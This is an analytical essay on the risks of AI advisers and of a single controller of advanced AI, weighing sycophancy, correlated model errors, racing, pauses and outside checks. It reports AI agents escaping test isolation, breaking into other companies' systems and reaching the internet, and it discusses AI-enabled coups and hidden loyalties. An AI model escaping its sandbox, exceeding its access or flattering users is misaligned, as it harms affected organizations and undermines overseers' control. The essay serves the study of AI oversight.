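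Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling* reports that users drifted into confident false beliefs significantly more often even when the chatbot flattered them only 10 percent of the time. The effect persisted when the chatbot stated only true facts, because it could still select facts that supported the user's view. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them did not eliminate the effect. Because the users were simulated, the study does not measure how often real users go wrong.

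A ruler who wants honest advice has one advantage over Mao. He can ask an AI model the same question many times, sometimes arguing for the policy and sometimes against it, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody could have tested a provincial party secretary this way. Developers can use the same kind of test to train sycophancy out of a model, if the ruler wants them to.

### Mistakes that models share

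A second copy of the same AI model is a poor source of a second opinion, because it has the same training and tends to make the same mistakes. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging the advice of a hundred advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 is only about as accurate as averaging the advice of 1.1 independent ones. Giving the copies different names or job titles does not reduce the correlation, though giving them different evidence might help.

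Models from different companies are less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree when both are right.

| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
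|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

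This makes it harder for one model to check another. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 percent of questions with four possible answers, and a second model with the same error rate checks it. If their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent of questions, so the check will miss about 7 percent of the first model's mistakes. If the second model instead errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the check will miss 30 percent of the mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

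Some of the agreement may be harmless. A few questions in these tests have wrong answer keys, so accurate models may be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people would probably choose the same ones. But mislabeled questions are unlikely to explain most of the effect, because Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well applicants fitted a job.

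They used those ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none, though some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for every firm. In a second simulation, firms did worst when they all relied on one randomly chosen model. They hired the best people when they all used the newest models, which shared more errors than a random selection but were more accurate. A more diverse set of advisers can therefore lead to worse decisions if those advisers are less accurate.

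Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and found that different models often produced very similar answers. In Li and Hai's committees of AI models, shared errors reduced the benefit of voting but did not eliminate it. The models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026. If models' errors continue to become more alike as accuracy improves, newer advisers will make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

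### Confident answers without knowledge

An adviser who doesn't know something should say so, but AI models sometimes guess instead. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If it guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest, it gives 88 answers, and about 20 percent of them are wrong. If it guesses wrongly on only 5 percent of the 30, about 2 percent of its answers are wrong.

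A ruler cannot easily tell which of a model's answers are guesses, and if he prefers decisive advisers, he may choose the model that guesses more. The danger is greatest in unusual situations, where models have little data to learn from and he may most need advice. To measure how often a model guesses, he would need questions with known answers, and people free to publish the results even if he did not want to hear them.

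### Many institutions with the same adviser

Shared AI advice could also weaken a pluralistic government. A legislature, a court and a statistical office may be legally independent, but if all three consult the same model, one mistake in its advice can mislead them all.

In the earlier example, three screening bodies each approved 30 percent of bad projects, and requiring all three to approve let through only 2.7 percent. Suppose all three follow the same AI model's verdict in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest. If the model also approves 30 percent of bad projects, about 16 percent will get through, even though each body still has a legal veto.

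A better model reduces the damage. If it approved only 5 percent of bad projects and the three bodies always followed it, 5 percent would get through, far fewer than with one human screen but still more than with three independent human screens. The bodies would do best to use the model's analysis while keeping some evidence and judgment of their own.

Buying models from several companies would help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would help less than the number of companies implies. It would protect better against deliberate interference, because whoever controls a single shared model could change the advice every institution receives, and each institution might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

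### What better information cannot fix

AI advice would be most useful when a ruler wants to know the truth about something he can measure, such as the size of a harvest. An honest forecast might also stop him from starting a war he would lose.

Correcting a policy also requires someone willing to act. In the earlier example of four steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, making measurement and reporting certain to succeed would raise the chance of correction from 41 to 64 percent. But if the ruler admitted his mistakes only one time in five, the chance would be 16 percent even with perfect information. Mao rejected Peng Dehuai's warning although he had other evidence for it, and Soviet leaders protected Lysenko for decades after the field trials.

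Better information cannot correct a ruler's harmful aims. In the Soviet famine of 1932–33, a precise map of where Ukrainian peasants had hidden their food would have made the famine worse by helping officials seize it. An AI adviser might argue with a ruler about values, but a ruler who dislikes its arguments can have it retrained.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognize that the political danger of centralization depends on whether anyone can hold the people in power to account. Egorov and Sonin observe that disasters such as the Great Leap typically combined a leader's miscalculation with institutions that gave better-informed subordinates no chance to stop him. AI might reduce the miscalculations. But to act as a check on the ruler, it would need the power to block his decisions, and he would have to be unable to switch it off or replace it, which would mean he was no longer in sole control.

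## What the record implies for one actor controlling advanced AI

Giving someone else the power to block a controller's decisions is not obviously an improvement. A person can accept the whole record on unchecked rulers and still think several independent developers of advanced AI would be more dangerous than one.

### The case for one controller

Companies that compete to build advanced AI have a reason to skip any precaution that would let a rival get ahead. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model decides how much care to take, care slows it down, and the first team to finish determines what happens to everyone. Adding teams can make disaster more likely, and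 so can telling teams how far along the others are, so openness can increase the danger. A sole developer would not have this reason to skip precautions, because it would have no rivals.

Forethought agrees that merging the West's projects would reduce racing among them, but doubts that it would reduce racing with China. Suppose the leading Western project is six months ahead of China and needs nine months for safety work. If pooling the West's computing power doubled the lead to twelve months, the merged project could do the work and still finish first. But if China responded by merging its own projects and the lead stayed at six months, the merged project would still be three months short of the time it needs.

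A single controller would also leave fewer actors able to start a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build, but nobody knew that before physicists had done the research. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb, 800 of the world's eight billion people would do so, and punishing them afterward would not undo the destruction. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

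He did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warned that the necessary surveillance could support tyranny. Even if the hypothesis is true, the authority that stops everyone else from using the dangerous technology could be an international body with courts and rotating leaders. The hypothesis supports a sole controller only if no shared authority could act firmly enough.

Security is a more practical argument for centralizing. If three projects each have a 10 percent chance of losing their models to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project with the same defenses. But Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses are ready. If those attacks raise its risk above 27 percent, the advantage disappears. Forethought thinks centralizing would do more to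 keep models from minor thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive if there were only one project.

Finally, a sole controller could halt AI development by itself. If four companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to a pause, the chance that all four agree is only 66 percent. A company that pauses alone can lose ground to the others, as OpenAI argued in a proposal summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

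### How one company stopped itself

OpenAI is a recent example of an actor halting its own work. In July 2026, during internal tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company paused some training for two weeks and adopted a new rule, which Fortune described in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring software would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and staff would pause the run at once if they could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

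On September 20, another OpenAI agent found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, roughly two hours later than the August rule allowed.

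OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models until October 1, and said it would not resume training the model involved. In November it set out its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without an internet connection, and monitoring stops the work if a model gets online anyway, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Research systems can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this does not shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

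This is fairly good evidence that a developer can stop itself even when stopping is expensive. It is weaker evidence about a sole controller, because OpenAI had rivals, reporters and legislators watching it. A sole controller would have no rival to fall behind, which should make it more willing to pause, but nobody would be pressing it to. Outsiders would also have no second developer to compare it with. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One of the two companies may have been wrong, but outsiders could at least see from their disagreement that the need for a pause was open to question.

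OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to resume. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should have to document a structured safety argument before continuing a major training run. The paper acknowledged that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If the developer writes the argument and also decides whether it is good enough, the same blind spot can affect both steps.

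### The four premises

The objection to a sole controller starts from the premise that every controller makes errors. The record supports this without exception, for elected governments as well as dictators, and AI companies have already made some ordinary ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

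The next premise is that a sole controller's errors reach everyone. The Great Leap Forward applied only in China, and in 1961 China could buy grain from Canada and Australia because their governments had not copied its policies. The premise holds for a sole controller of advanced AI, but it is a weaker reason to prefer pluralism in AI than in farming, because one AI developer among ten might release something that harms all ten, whereas a bad farm policy harms the country that adopts it.

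No historical case fully tests the premise that nobody else can detect, refuse or reverse a controller's errors, because every past ruler had neighbors and human subordinates, and eventually died. There is good evidence for the milder claim that mistakes lasted longer and killed more people where others could not refuse, as after Mao purged Peng Dehuai. Jost's work on foreign policy weakens the premise somewhat, since some autocrats organized their officials well enough to catch bad information. The premise also cannot be true of every controller, because a single project might answer to a court.

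The remaining premise, that some errors with advanced AI are permanent, is untested. The deaths from famine in China and Ukraine were permanent, but both societies survived. No AI system has yet caused harm from which a society could not recover, so the premise rests on arguments about what future systems could do. If it is true, it is an argument against having many independent developers as well as against having a sole controller.

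### How an AI controller would differ from past rulers

Most of the record concerns states, which tax people and command armies. An AI company does neither, and its employees can resign, its customers can leave and a court can order it to stop. The evidence about dictators therefore probably exaggerates the danger from a company that remains subject to the law. This difference shrinks if the company and the state become more closely tied. Forethought expects that a single American project would be closer to the government than several would be, partly because there is only one president to oversee them, and that the project and the government would become less independent of each other. A coalition of countries in which every member had a veto would block dangerous projects but might also fail to agree on urgent ones.

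Past rulers also needed other people to carry out their orders. Ceaușescu fell on December 22, 1989, after the Romanian army changed sides. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always required.

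If an order needs ten officers and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 percent. If ten copies of one AI model do the work instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, and the chance of a refusal falls to about 10 percent. Developers could train the model to refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do, but a sole controller could retrain it to obey. Forethought adds that a single project could more easily build a secret loyalty to one person into its model without anyone noticing.

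Human subordinates restrained rulers, but they also introduced errors. Chinese officials falsified harvest figures and beat villagers for hiding grain that did not exist. Replacing such people with machines would remove some sources of error along with some sources of resistance.

An AI system can also act on a false assumption many more times before anyone corrects it. A ministry that makes 10 decisions a day on a false assumption, and takes a month to notice, has made about 300 bad decisions. An AI system that makes 10,000 a day has made about 33 times as many, even if somebody notices within a day. In the September incident, two and a half hours were enough for an agent to send questions to an outside chatbot. The same delay could matter much more with a more capable system. Stan also cites Bloomberg's point that large models run across data centers built to avoid single points of failure,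 and this redundancy makes a bad system harder to switch off.

The largest difference may be that a lasting monopoly would have no successors. The four mistaken policies examined earlier, from Lysenko's biology to the British poll tax, all ended after a leader lost power. An organization run largely by AI need not age or retire. A law could give it a fixed term, but someone outside the organization would have to be able to enforce that law. In 1982, after the experience of Mao's rule, China limited its president to two terms. Its legislature abolished the limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2.

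### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The sole controller might be an AI system. In November 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand over decisions to one. Mills reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly said it was preferable to let AI make "life-critical" decisions once it far surpassed human intelligence, and had suggested that AI might one day distribute economic resources. Supporters of this view think if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

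Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman wanted people to keep agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them think it would be good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favored surrendering free will to AI. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human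 control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

The three men's stated positions are closer than the tone of their argument suggests. All three oppose government by AI and run companies or divisions that automate more work every year. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and held that people should govern themselves even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, so his objection would apply even to a controller that was never wrong. The historical record provides a separate reason for caution that would persuade even someone who cares only about results.

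Castro's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but a system that completes enough tasks can in effect govern. If one company's model designed most drugs, wrote most software and advised most ministries, a flaw in it would reach almost everyone, though nobody had voted to give the model authority. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. People could then still have the legal right to overrule an AI system but not know when they should.

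### Outside checks in 2026

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has come closest to acting as an outside check on the leading developers. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That may not be true of Anthropic's next models. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

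Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither. It was less open the next month, after giving METR much more access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers. A sole developer would not have this reason for secrecy, which is a point in favor of centralization, though a government project would probably have other reasons.

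METR could still publish its conclusions, including one that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Preparing for an outside inspection can expose mistakes before the inspector reads anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behavior for cases in which a model reached the internet during security tests, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

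Inspectors make mistakes as well. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Each additional evaluator with access to a powerful model adds another place where something can go wrong, but relying on a single evaluator is also risky. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so any blind spot in METR's methods would have affected its view of all four.

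In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last reason matters most. In the screening model's terms, METR is an adviser rather than a screen, because it can report that an AI model is dangerous but cannot stop the company from training it. Its reports can still be useful, since legislators and rival companies can read them, but someone other than METR has to act on them.

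Amodei has proposed giving that power to the government. In September he asked every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and such evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that human evaluators would have some time to find mistakes before AI systems built on them. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced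 AI first.

The law would restrain Amodei's company, Anthropic, among others, and Anthropic was leading the race when he proposed slowing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave the states free to go further. That would give the country more than one regulator that could catch an error. Amodei and Mowshowitz also both want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but neither thinks liability is enough. It can deter carelessness and pay for repairs, but it cannot undo a permanent loss.

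Stan describes a House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and a Senate bill that would leave that power with the companies. Only the House bill would create a check that a developer could not overrule.

### Four arrangements compared

The number of developers and the number of vetoes are separate choices, and the screening model can give a rough idea of how much each matters. The table uses the earlier example, in which each actor independently approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. The last column assumes a step so plainly dangerous that each actor has only a 1 percent chance of approving it. It also assumes that any developer's decision to go ahead affects the whole world.

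| Arrangement | Good projects that go ahead | Bad projects that go ahead | Chance of the dangerous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked controller | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| One project, two outside vetoes | 51% | 2.7% | 0.0001% |
| Four rival projects | 99.8% | 76% | 3.9% |
| A hundred developers | Nearly all | Nearly all | 63% |

For errors that nobody can contain or undo, a single project with outside vetoes does best by a wide margin, and an unchecked controller does better than rivals who can each act alone. Spreading the technology among many developers is the worst arrangement, even if every developer is careful. The vetoes also block almost half of the good projects, including some that might have saved lives.

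Most errors are less severe, and the ranking changes when each developer's mistakes harm only its own customers. Like the ten regional rulers in the earlier example, four rivals would do as much harm on average as one controller but would rarely all fail together. Customers of a failing company can also see that other companies are doing better and switch to them. Wide diffusion has the same advantages on a larger scale, and it makes abuse by any one developer easier to escape.

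Rivals can also share vetoes. If the four projects in the table all needed approval from the same two outside bodies, 64 percent of good projects and 6.8 percent of bad ones would go ahead. Those rates are much closer to those of the single project with vetoes than to those of the four rivals acting freely. Forethought suggests a version of this, in which several projects compete but need a central body's approval to train much more capable models. It also describes a limited central project that would train and test the basic models, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either plan matters more than the number of projects, and the figures in the table are consistent with that view.

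It makes sense to require every body's consent to start a risky training run but to let any one body stop it. Suppose three bodies, judging independently, each recognize 80 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly object to 10 percent of safe ones. If any of them can order a halt, they stop 99 percent of the dangerous runs and interrupt 27 percent of the safe ones. If all three must agree, they stop only 51 percent of the dangerous runs. An interruption usually delays a run by a few days, while a missed danger could do far more harm.

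All of these figures depend on the judges making different mistakes, which is less likely if they all consult the same AI model. The figures also depend on the vetoes being enforced, so a project powerful enough to ignore its regulators would belong in the first row, whatever its legal status.

### What restrained autocracies suggest

The closest historical parallel to a single project with checks is probably an institutionalized autocracy, whose leader faces some restraint. Blattman and colleagues found that such regimes grew about as fast as democracies, while personalist ones grew more slowly. If the same were true of AI, a single project could perform well without competitors, as long as someone could restrain its leader.

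The parallel is a better argument for checks than for a single project. In the better-run autocracies, other people's power to remove leaders restrained them. During Mexico's long period of one-party rule, presidents were extremely powerful but left office after six years, and the party outlasted them. An evaluator who only has access to the project has no such power. A legislature or an independent board might have it, though when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned. Knutsen's results are another reason for caution, since he found that well-organized parties were associated with faster growth but legislatures with stronger formal powers were not.

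Growth is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most here. The results of institutionalized autocracies still varied much more than those of democracies, and the worst result matters more than the average when a technology could do permanent harm. Inflated statistics may also explain part of these autocracies' apparent success. All of them also had neighboring states, which a worldwide project would not have.
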